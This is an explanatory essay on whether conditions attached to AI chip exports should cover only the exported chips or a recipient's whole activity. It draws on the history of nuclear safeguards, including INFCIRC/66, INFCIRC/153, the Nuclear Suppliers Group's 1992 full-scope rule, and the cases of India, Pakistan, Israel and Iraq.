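# Item-specific and full-scope conditions on exported AI chips

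## What a supply condition can cover

A government that controls exports of an item can block them or allow them on certain conditions. Such a supply condition is something the recipient must do, or not do, in return for permission to import the item. Nuclear suppliers have set these conditions on reactors and fuel since the 1950s. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and now sets conditions on some of the exports it allows.

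Supply conditions vary in what they demand and in how much of the recipient's activity they cover. An exporter of AI chips can ask a recipient for promises about those chips alone, or about all its AI work, including work on chips the recipient makes at home or buys from another supplier.

### Chips, data centres and licences

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic in AI models, which is mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, AI chips are the most important physical input to AI. Developers need them to train a model, a long computation that sets its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and to run the finished model. The processing capacity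 the chips supply is called compute.

Companies train and run AI systems such as ChatGPT on thousands of chips at once, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The primer cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, roughly 27% from better chips and 33% from longer training. The chips must exchange data quickly, so operators pack them close together, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* attributes the exceptional power density of these sites to that layout. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* defines an AI data centre as one or more nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that share a hardware owner or a facility operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The owner of the chips, the operator of the site and the customer whose model runs there can be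 separate companies, so it matters which of them a condition binds.

Very few firms can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates the logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the computing circuits, and also packages logic and memory together. The fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Design is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* puts Nvidia's share of total AI compute above 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the remainder. All three are American companies, so the US government can stop their sales directly. It can also control chips made in foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to foreign-made goods when their makers use US technology.

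A buyer that Washington refuses therefore has few, if any, other suppliers. China has its own chip designer, Huawei, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. A recipient's domestic compute is the compute it gets from chips it designed or made itself, outside the exporter's supply.

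The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the American rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether a chip needs a licence depends on where it is going, who will use it and how powerful it is. Power is usually measured by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's computing rate weighted by the bit length of the numbers it processes. BIS and other agencies review exporters' licence applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau. In return, the exporter had to certify, among other things, that the sale would not delay American customers' orders, that an independent US laboratory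 would test samples from every shipment, and that the buyer would screen whoever used the chips remotely. The exporter signs the certificate but must first obtain the screening promise from the buyer, so an American licence can set terms for a company abroad.

### Scope and content

The scope of a condition is how much of the recipient's activity it covers, and its content is what it demands within that scope. An exporter can write the same content, such as a ban on resale or a duty to run safety tests on new models, with a narrow or broad scope. The narrow versions bar the buyer from reselling the chips in the shipment and require it to test any model it trains on them. The broad versions bar anyone in the country from sending AI chips to a third country, including locally made chips, and require tests of every large model that anyone there trains on any hardware.

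In principle, any condition can apply at any scope, but some are harder to extend to a whole country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes looser limits for chips that can show roughly where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a signal, and the time the reply takes indicates the chip's position to within tens or hundreds of miles. A vendor can offer this feature in the chips it sells, but a country-wide condition would also require the recipient country's own designers to build it into their chips. A country-wide ban on resale would not require changes to any chip.

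A rule that names countries or firms may still cover only imported chips. BIS's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for licensing, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* recounts. Under one exception, each firm in a middle-tier country could import up to 1,700 chips of the H100 class a year without a licence. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024.) The cap counted only chips imported under the exception, so a firm with 50,000 domestically made chips would have faced the same limit as a firm with none and could have used the 50,000 as it liked. A condition's scope depends on what the recipient would have to do to break it. If only an act involving an imported chip would break it, the condition covers only imported chips, even if the rule names firms or countries. BIS announced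 in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

### From one chip to a whole state

The narrowest scope in common use covers the chip and what the recipient makes with it. Under the January 2026 rule, for example, if a Chinese buyer planned to rent out its chips over the internet, BIS required the exporter to verify that neither the buyer nor its customers would transfer model weights trained on those chips to any user not listed in the licence, unless BIS authorised it. The condition does not cover a model that the same company trains on Huawei hardware. BIS gave no rule for a model whose training starts on H200s and finishes on Huawei chips. Any condition of this type will eventually need one, because a developer can move a half-trained model between machines.

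A condition can instead attach to the data centre. Tang and Tran (2026) point out in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that companies can rent time on chips they never import, and in November 2026 BIS issued a rule on such rentals. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to ensure that nobody could use data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each. Sites that share resources as a unified whole count as one data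 centre. The threshold applies to the whole facility, so a new chip can need a licence because of customers the facility already serves.

A company-scope condition would cover everything the buyer does, at every site and on every make of chip. For instance, a cloud company might be allowed to import chips only if it agreed to safety-test every large model it trains, including those it trains on another supplier's chips. The Diffusion Rule leaned in this direction. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* summarises the rule as meant to give access to the most advanced US models and large chip clusters to "entities and destinations" willing to accept certain safety and security measures. Regulators using company scope must also define where a company ends. US rules often do this by tracing ownership to the ultimate parent, so a Singapore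 subsidiary of a Beijing parent counts as Chinese.

The widest condition covers a whole state, as in nuclear trade. Before 1992, the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, called for safeguards only on supplied items and what recipients made with them. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 1992 the suppliers made new exports depend on safeguards over all of a recipient's peaceful nuclear activity, including plants it had built without help. A chip exporter could in principle do the same by selling only to states that accept a rule for every large training run on their territory, whether on imported or home-made chips. Whether it should is an open question that depends on how easily recipients could sidestep a narrower rule, whether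 anyone could check compliance with a wider one, and whether buyers would agree to it.

An item-specific condition covers only the exported item and what the recipient makes with it. A full-scope condition covers all of the recipient's activity of the relevant kind, whatever equipment it uses. A company-wide condition is a borderline case, because it covers everything one buyer does but may leave out most such activity in the buyer's country. In the nuclear field, "full-scope" refers to a whole state's activity. The same usage suits chips, because a government can move work from a company that has signed a condition to one that has not.

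### An imaginary recipient

Suppose a country has 600,000 imported AI chips and 400,000 domestic ones, and its companies rent no compute abroad. Chips differ widely in speed, so both figures are in H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses computing power as a number of Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts each of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents because it can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. If the country's own chips are slower than an H100, it has more than 400,000 of them. The conversion relies on specifications on paper, which can differ from real performance.

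A million H100-equivalents would be more than enough for the country to do serious AI development. The leading data centres held about 100,000 in mid-2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected 1.4 million for the most powerful site of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2. The split between imports and home production is also plausible. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese factories would make that year.

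Suppose the exporter attaches one condition to every chip it sells, forbidding training runs above a set size without notice to the exporter. Runs above that size are the covered activity, meaning the AI work that the condition forbids or regulates. Of the home-made chips, 50,000 are in data centres that also house imported ones. Another 150,000 belong to companies that own imported chips but keep the two kinds at separate sites. The last 200,000 belong to firms and state laboratories that import no chips. The content of the condition is the same in every row below.

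| Scope of the condition | Chips it covers | Home-made chips outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip and what the recipient makes with it | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| The data centre | 650,000 | 350,000 |
| The company | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| The state | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The number of chips that the data-centre and company conditions cover depends on where the home-made chips are and who owns them, and the recipient can change both. If the operators move the 50,000 home-made chips out of the shared buildings, the data-centre condition covers only 600,000 chips, the same number as the item-specific condition, and the country loses no compute.

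## Item-specific safeguards in nuclear supply

The nuclear counterpart of a chip-only condition is an agreement that puts particular reactors, plants and materials under safeguards, but not the rest of a country's programme. Such agreements follow a model text, *The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), usually called INFCIRC/66. The IAEA issued its first safeguards system in 1961, extended it to large reactors in 1964 and rewrote it in 1965. It then added rules for plants that reprocess used fuel (1966) and plants that convert uranium and fabricate fuel (1968).

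The text's provisions bind a state only if it signs a safeguards agreement that includes them. The state promises not to use the covered items for any military purpose and gives the IAEA the right to check. The IAEA keeps an inventory for each agreement, as its *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) explains. The main part lists the supplied items and anything derived from them. A subsidiary part lists any other facility, including a domestically built one, while it holds material from the main part. An inactive part lists material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards or for which it has suspended them. Inspectors have no right to enter a plant that is not on the inventory.

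### What brings material under safeguards

Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/66 sets out when safeguards apply to nuclear material, meaning uranium, thorium or plutonium. Supply triggers them when an exporter and an importer submit the goods to the IAEA as a term of the sale, or when the IAEA arranges the supply itself. A state can also voluntarily submit a plant it built alone. According to the IAEA, one agreement of this type covered all of a state's nuclear activities, so the legal form allowed full coverage, and the narrower scope of the others was a choice.

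Paragraph 19(d) extends safeguards to any material that a state produces, processes or uses in a supplied reactor or plant. Every uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium, because part of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which can be used in nuclear weapons. In a supplied reactor, that plutonium falls under safeguards even though the supplier never shipped it, and so does uranium from the state's own mines once it goes into the reactor.

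Under paragraph 19(e), safeguards also follow material into plants that no outside supplier provided. If a state burns safeguarded fuel in a reactor of its own design, safeguards apply to the plutonium that results. If it then uses that plutonium as fuel somewhere else, they apply to the plutonium this produces and to every later generation.

Some agreements also cover plants that a state builds from transferred technology. In 1978 the main suppliers, then known as the London Group and later as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made this a general condition for certain technologies. A buyer had to accept safeguards on any facility it built with the know-how, according to the United Nations Secretariat's *Other Activities Relevant to Article III* (1995). An item-specific condition could therefore cover a plant with no imported parts. The condition is probably hard to apply, since someone has to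 show that the plant's design came from the transfer and not from the state's own engineers or the open literature.

Item-specific safeguards thus covered much more than the supplied item, but they did not cover any plant that a state built with its own knowledge and ran on its own material.

### One imported reactor and one home-built reactor

Suppose a state has two reactors, each able to make 20 kg of plutonium a year. It imported one under an INFCIRC/66 agreement and designed and built the other itself. It mines some uranium and buys more abroad under safeguards. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) gives estimates for India based on roughly 4 kg of plutonium per warhead. At that rate, each reactor can make enough for five warheads a year.

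| Reactor | Fuel | Plutonium under safeguards (kg a year) | Plutonium outside (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Imported uranium | 20 | 0 |
| Imported | Home-mined uranium | 20 | 0 |
| Home-built | Home-mined uranium | 0 | 20 |
| Home-built | Imported uranium | 20 | 0 |
| Home-built | Mixed, 25% of fissionable isotopes from safeguarded fuel | 5 | 15 |
| Home-built | Mixed, 30% of fissionable isotopes from safeguarded fuel | 20 | 0 |

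The figures for mixed fuel follow from paragraph 23. The IAEA divides the amount of fissionable isotopes (the ones that sustain the chain reaction) in the safeguarded fuel by the total amount in the reactor. If the ratio is below 0.3, safeguards apply only to that fraction of the plutonium. At 0.3 or above, they apply to all of it. Going from 29% to 30% therefore raises the safeguarded plutonium from 5.8 kg to 20 kg, which gives a state that wants unsafeguarded plutonium an incentive to keep the ratio just below 0.3. The rule is arbitrary, but it settles how to treat mixed inputs, a question BIS left open for AI models.

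A state that wants weapons will normally use imported fuel in the imported reactor and its own uranium in its domestic reactor. It ends the year with 20 kg of plutonium under safeguards and 20 kg outside them, without having broken any promise. Critics add that the imported fuel leaves the state more domestic uranium for weapons.

Paragraph 26(b) releases domestically mined uranium from safeguards once the operators have removed it from the imported reactor and separated out the plutonium. The plutonium stays on the inventory.

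### Substitution and mixing

Plutonium from the two reactors is chemically identical, and a state may have practical reasons to use one batch in place of another. With the IAEA's agreement, paragraph 26(d) lets the state remove material from safeguards if it replaces it with the same element from outside safeguards. The replacement must contain at least the same weight of fissionable isotopes, at a similar or higher concentration.

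In the example, the state could remove safeguards from 20 kg of the imported reactor's plutonium by submitting 20 kg of the same quality from the home-built one. Safeguards would still cover 20 kg, and the state would have no more unsafeguarded plutonium than before. The concentration test matters because plutonium varies in its share of fissionable isotopes. Fuel that stays in a reactor for a long time yields reactor-grade plutonium, which has a lower share than weapon-grade plutonium. A state should not be able to substitute reactor-grade plutonium for weapon-grade, even by offering more of it, although INFCIRC/66 does not define "similar".

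Under paragraph 25, the IAEA can also suspend safeguards for up to six months on the plutonium in used fuel while a state reprocesses it. In exchange, the state must place under safeguards uranium enriched to at least 90%, with as much uranium-235 by weight as there is plutonium.

Mixing safeguarded and unsafeguarded material requires a separate calculation. Suppose a fuel plant blends 10 kg of safeguarded plutonium, 90% of it fissionable, with 40 kg of unsafeguarded plutonium that is 70% fissionable. The safeguarded plutonium supplies 9 kg of the 37 kg of fissionable isotopes, or 24%, which is too little to bring the whole blend under safeguards by the 0.3 test. The IAEA instead determines how much of the blend to safeguard by multiplying weight by the square of the fissionable fraction. The original material has a value of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. The blend is 74% fissionable, so a portion of w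 kg has a value of w × 0.74², and w must be at least 14.8 kg to match. Safeguards then cover nearly 15 kg instead of the original 10 kg, which makes up for the blend's lower quality.

Some nuclear material is exempt from safeguards because the quantity is small. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt up to 1 kg of plutonium in total, and plutonium is also exempt if it comes from a reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year. Both amounts are well below what a warhead needs.

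### How long safeguards last

Safeguards on nuclear material end when the state returns it to the supplier, uses it up, dilutes it beyond practical recovery or substitutes something else for it. Under paragraph 26(f), they also end when the agreement expires. This was a serious weakness because a state could in principle accept safeguards on a reactor for a fixed term and store the plutonium until the term ended.

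In 1973 the IAEA's Board of Governors agreed to two principles for new safeguards agreements, set out in a memorandum reproduced in *Gov/1621* (Varadarajan 2008). An agreement should last as long as the recipient uses the supplied items. When it ends, the obligations should continue for everything already on the inventory, including plutonium from a supplied reactor, so ending the agreement only stops the parties from adding new items. India's 2008 safeguards agreement refers to this memorandum for its termination terms.

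A supplier that moves from item-specific to full-scope safeguards conditions gets more coverage but weaker terms in two respects. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, a comprehensive safeguards agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty stays in force only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. The study also notes that item-specific agreements, which follow INFCIRC/66, rule out every military use of the items, while a comprehensive agreement lets a state withdraw material for non-explosive military purposes such as submarine propulsion, under an arrangement with the IAEA.

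### Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Until 1970, suppliers decided for themselves whether to ask for safeguards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force that year, required its members to do so. Under Article III.1, members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Article III.2 bars members from providing nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is "subject to the safeguards required by this article". This rule applies to sales to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, because the treaty counts only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states.

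Fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what Article III.2 required. In 1974 the group's members published three conditions for sales to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty: no use in nuclear explosives, IAEA safeguards, and no re-export to another such state unless it accepts safeguards too (Zangger Committee, 2000). The conditions are triggered by the sale of goods on a "trigger list". They apply to the exported material, and to any material the buyer produces, processes or uses in the facility that the exported equipment is for. Primary coolant pumps are on the list, so selling one pump brings all of that reactor's fuel and plutonium under safeguards, but not those of the reactor next door. According to the United Nations Secretariat, the suppliers thought at the time that covering whole facilities would be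 enough to hinder diversion.

The treaty's wording also supports a broader reading. Only the last sentence of Article III.1 describes what the article's safeguards cover, which is all material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. If those are "the safeguards required by this article", an exporter may not sell to a state that has only some of its plants under safeguards. Oddly, the narrow reading also meant that a state in the treaty had to open its whole civilian programme to inspectors in order to import a reactor, while a state outside it had to open only the reactor. Developing countries in the treaty complained that suppliers did too little to distinguish members from non-members.

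The reply is that III.1 binds "each non-nuclear-weapon State Party", and that III.2 requires safeguards on "the" material, which most naturally means the material in the sale or in the plant that the equipment serves. On this view, the disputed phrase identifies a kind of safeguards without specifying how much of a country they cover. When the Zangger Committee quoted the article in 2000, it added "IAEA safeguards" in brackets after the phrase.

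The text does not settle the matter, but the members' later conduct favours the narrow reading. Their 1975 review conference noted the suppliers' requirements and urged suppliers to extend safeguards to all peaceful nuclear activities in importing states outside the treaty. The members probably would not have needed to urge this if they had agreed that the treaty already required it, though the wording may have been a compromise with those who thought it did. At the 1980 conference, disagreement over whether to make full scope a condition of supply was one reason members could not agree on a final declaration. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the condition in 1992 and exempted India from it in 2008. The Zangger Committee was still considering it in October 2000, according to the US government's International Information Programs.

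### Pakistan, India and Israel

Pakistan comes closest to the state with two reactors. All its civilian reactors are under IAEA safeguards, including four power reactors that China supplied at Chashma, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in four other reactors, at Khushab, the oldest of which started up in 1997 or 1998. South Asian Voices' *Prospects for Civilian Plutonium Management in Pakistan and South Asia* reports that Pakistan makes the uranium fuel for these reactors itself and that its home-built fuel-cycle plants are outside safeguards. It also enriches uranium for weapons at Kahuta and Gadwal. *Countries*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates that by the start of 2024 Pakistan had about 580 kg of plutonium and 5.3 tonnes of highly enriched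 uranium, give or take 1.5 tonnes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Arsenal and Missile Types* estimates that Pakistan currently produces enough material for 14 to 27 warheads a year.

Some of India's heavy-water power reactors are also under safeguards, while others are not. IPFM's *Countries* estimates that India has separated about 0.4 tonnes of plutonium from the used fuel of the safeguarded reactors and 9.9 tonnes from the rest, with an uncertainty of more than 5 tonnes on the larger figure. This is reactor-grade plutonium, and IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) does not count it as directly available for weapons, because India uses it to fuel its first breeder reactor. However, a breeder makes more plutonium than it consumes. Paragraph 19(e) would have brought the new plutonium under safeguards too if India had fuelled the breeder with safeguarded plutonium.

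India's weapon-grade plutonium comes from two research reactors near Mumbai, neither under IAEA safeguards. CIRUS ran until 2010, and the larger Dhruva started up in 1985 and still runs. The Week reports an IPFM estimate that India had about 730 kg of this plutonium at the start of 2026, plus or minus 170 kg, or enough for 140 to 225 warheads. India also enriches uranium outside safeguards, mainly for submarine fuel.

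Dhruva and the Khushab reactors show what item-specific safeguards leave out. CIRUS, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, is a different case because it was imported. Canada agreed to supply it in 1956, before the IAEA existed, in return for a promise of peaceful use. Inspecting the reactor under the later INFCIRC/66 rules would have covered the plutonium used in the test without requiring full-scope safeguards.

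The same is true of Israel's main source of plutonium. Under a 1975 agreement, the IAEA safeguards a 5-megawatt research reactor in Israel and some heavy water from the United States. It does not safeguard the larger reactor near Dimona, which France built and which started up in December 1963, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that Israel had 750 to 1,110 kg of plutonium at the start of 2023. The range is wide partly because nobody outside Israel knows how much of the reactor's time was spent making tritium, a hydrogen isotope that boosts the yield of warheads. If France had made IAEA safeguards a condition of the sale, they would have covered all of that plutonium.

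## Full-scope safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply

An exporter that wants to bring plants like Dhruva and the Khushab reactors under safeguards has to ask for more than inspection of its own goods. It can refuse to sell a reactor, or even a pump, until the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activity.

### What a comprehensive agreement covers

Full-scope safeguards usually take the legal form of a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the model text, INFCIRC/153, in 1971 for states that join the NPT without nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 1, the state accepts safeguards on all uranium, thorium and plutonium in all peaceful nuclear activities on its territory or under its control anywhere. These safeguards apply regardless of who supplied a reactor or where its uranium came from, unlike safeguards under INFCIRC/66.

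The state first reports all the nuclear material it holds and sends the IAEA design information for each plant. The IAEA divides the plants into areas and checks the balance of material in each. Suppose a plutonium store opens the year with 100 kg, receives 20 kg and ships out 15 kg. It should hold 105 kg at the end. If inspectors measure only 103 kg, the IAEA has to judge whether the 2 kg gap is measurement error or means that someone has taken plutonium. It compares such gaps with 8 kg, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb after losses in manufacture.

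For the state with one imported and one home-built reactor, INFCIRC/153 would put under safeguards all 40 kg of the plutonium it produces each year, instead of 20 kg. The 30% test for mixed fuel and the rules for swapping one batch of plutonium for another would become largely unnecessary, because the state would have no lawful stock of unsafeguarded plutonium to mix or swap. If it wanted plutonium for weapons, it would have to divert some from a plant that inspectors visit or build a plant they do not know about.

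In some respects a comprehensive agreement, which follows INFCIRC/153, covers less than an INFCIRC/66 agreement. An INFCIRC/66 inventory can list a reactor or a shipment of heavy water, but safeguards under INFCIRC/153 apply to equipment only when it contains nuclear material. Full accounting begins once uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so it does not cover mines and mills. On routine visits, inspectors go only to agreed points inside declared plants.

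### Why suppliers adopted the condition

India's 1974 nuclear test led the main exporters to begin meeting in London in 1975. Canada and the Soviet Union were among the governments that wanted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, but France and West Germany opposed this. West Germany had just agreed to sell Brazil reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant, and France had a contract for a reprocessing plant in Pakistan. Neither Brazil nor Pakistan belonged to the NPT. The guidelines the group published in 1978 required item-specific rather than full-scope safeguards.

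The United States then adopted the wider condition on its own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 barred exports of reactors and fuel to non-nuclear-weapon states without full-scope safeguards, after a transition of about two years, unless the president granted a waiver. The first hard case was Tarapur, an Indian power station that the United States had built and promised to fuel. President Carter approved further shipments in 1980. The House voted to block them, but the Senate allowed them by two votes. In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, and France did not require full-scope safeguards. The United States had lost a customer because of the law, and no more Indian plants had come under safeguards.

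The condition therefore needed the support of the other large exporters, which adopted it at the end of the Cold War. Germany announced in 1990 that it would require full-scope safeguards in new contracts. France and Britain followed in 1991, when France also decided to join the NPT. These decisions removed the main opposition inside the group.

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War added urgency to the push for full-scope safeguards. It probably explains the timing of the suppliers' decision better than its content, because Iraq already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement and would have met the new condition. Iraq had relied heavily on dual-use goods, meaning industrial equipment that also has nuclear uses, and the suppliers dealt with those separately. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1992), the 27 member states that met in Warsaw agreed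 on export guidelines for some 65 dual-use items as well as on full-scope safeguards.

### The Warsaw statement, clause by clause

The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (INFCIRC/405, 1992) contains the decision, dated 3 April 1992. The decision has four clauses on supply and an appeal to exporters outside the group.

Clause (a) contains the rule. Suppliers should not authorise transfers of trigger-list goods or technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless it has brought into force an agreement with the IAEA. That agreement must require safeguards on all nuclear material in the state's "current and future peaceful nuclear activities". Several of these terms limit the rule or extend it:

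- The rule applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states. Suppliers can sell to Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States without it. India, Pakistan and Israel count as non-nuclear-weapon states here, as they do in the NPT.
- The agreement must be in force when the supplier authorises the sale, so a signature or a promise to negotiate is not enough.
- "Future" prevents a state from submitting the plants it has today and building the next one outside safeguards.
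- "Peaceful" leaves out military activity. An NPT member has given up nuclear weapons, so for members the exclusion covers only uses such as submarine fuel. A state outside the treaty could in principle call its home-built reactors military and submit the rest.

The group's press statement described the policy as covering "all current and future nuclear activities", but the clause itself covers only peaceful ones. NPT members addressed this gap in 1995, when their review conference called on suppliers to require both full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. Neither the clause nor the 1995 text requires NPT membership. Argentina and Brazil signed a comprehensive agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, years before they joined the treaty.

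Clause (b) allows a supplier, in exceptional cases, to sell to a state without full-scope safeguards if the goods are essential for the safe operation of existing facilities and those facilities are under safeguards. The item-specific rule applies to these sales instead. Suppliers should tell one another when they intend to use the exception, and consult if appropriate, but do not need one another's consent. Russia used the exception in 2001 to send fuel to Tarapur. Nearly all the other members objected, with good reason, since an operator with no fuel can shut a reactor down safely.

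Clause (c) exempts existing agreements and contracts, though it urges suppliers to bring all their exports into line. It sets no end date and does not require members to list the deals they consider exempt. Russia relied on a 1988 agreement between India and the Soviet Union to build two reactors at Kudankulam in India. The clause also treats a contract for one named reactor the same as a broad cooperation agreement, which a government can stretch to cover later sales.

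Clause (d) lets any supplier impose stricter conditions, and US law does. The criteria in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs US nuclear cooperation agreements, include full-scope safeguards, US consent before the partner enriches or reprocesses US-supplied material, and a right to demand the goods back after a violation (Arms Control Association, 2026). The safeguards criterion covers the whole state and some of the others apply to the exported item, so a single agreement can combine both kinds of condition.

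The statement ends with a request that all other exporters adopt the same policy. China was not yet a member. The statement sets no penalty, and each government decides for itself whether an exception applies.

### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

China contracted to build Pakistan's first power reactor at Chashma in 1991 and signed for a second in 2004, shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Both deals were older than China's commitment to the group, so clause (c) plausibly covered them. In 2010 China confirmed that it would build two more. It argued that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered the new reactors, while the United States and others replied that China had not mentioned them when it joined. China later built two larger reactors near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022, and began building a fifth at Chashma at the end of 2024.

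All the operating reactors that China supplied to Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, so China has complied with the rule that applied before 1992. But Pakistan's weapons plants have remained outside safeguards, and the Warsaw statement was meant to prevent nuclear exports to countries in that position. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) concluded that Russia's exports to India, and then China's to Pakistan, had tested the group's credibility. The other members had no good way to stop either supplier. They could protest, or retaliate by loosening their own rules, which would have weakened the condition further.

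### The exemption for India

The suppliers openly waived the condition for India. The United States wanted to resume nuclear trade with India, and in 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope criterion in American law. India divided its programme into civilian and military parts and offered to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards, up from six. It also promised to keep its moratorium on nuclear tests and to sign an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed by consensus that members could sell trigger-list goods to India for use in safeguarded civilian plants.

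Supporters of the exemption argued that India was never going to give up its weapons, so the choice was between eight more reactors under safeguards and none. They added that India had not spread nuclear technology to others. Critics answered that India gained access to the world market while leaving eight power reactors and its weapons plants outside safeguards, and could now save its own uranium for weapons. They also worried about the effect on states that had given up nuclear weapons and had understood nuclear trade to be part of their reward, since India now had the trade without giving up its weapons.

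The supporters were probably right that insisting on full scope would not have changed India's policy, since it had not done so in 16 years. But the critics have the stronger argument about the rule itself. After 2008 the suppliers could no longer present the condition as a fixed principle, because they had shown that they would set it aside for an important enough buyer. The United States also gained little commercially. The Arms Control Association notes that no American company has sold India a reactor since.

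### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Pakistan and India refused the full-scope condition, but Iraq accepted a comprehensive agreement in 1972 and evaded it. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the fuel of its declared research reactors, and found it all accounted for. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings at the same centre and at undeclared sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel between two inspections, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

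Safeguards have to check whether a state's declaration is accurate (correctness) and whether it leaves anything out (completeness). The IAEA's routine inspections were designed to check correctness. An inspector who counts every fuel rod at a declared reactor learns nothing about a workshop 50 km away. The comprehensive agreement legally required Iraq to declare all its nuclear material, but it gave inspectors few ways to find out whether Iraq had.

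INFCIRC/153 allows the IAEA to request special inspections beyond the routine ones, and after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme the Board of Governors confirmed that these could include undeclared places. The IAEA made such a request to North Korea in 1993, after its analysis of plutonium samples did not match North Korea's account of how much it had separated. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Accounting had exposed the incomplete declaration only because the hidden plutonium had left traces at a declared plant.

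### The Additional Protocol and the 2011 rule

In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved a model Additional Protocol to help inspectors look for undeclared activity. According to the Arms Control Association, it expands on a comprehensive agreement in several ways. The state has to report more, including on research and relevant imports. Inspectors can visit uranium mines and places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge factories. They can inspect any building at a nuclear site at short notice and ask for access to undeclared locations to resolve inconsistencies. The protocol also provides for environmental sampling over wide areas, but only once the Board has approved the procedures.

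A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement based on INFCIRC/153 has already agreed to safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The Additional Protocol does not widen that commitment, but it gives inspectors more ways to find out whether the state has kept it. With both agreements in force, the IAEA can eventually draw what it calls a broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use.

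The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but Carlson (2026) counts 55 of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities as having accepted it. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt and Syria are among those without one in force. Iran applied it provisionally under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped after the United States left the deal.

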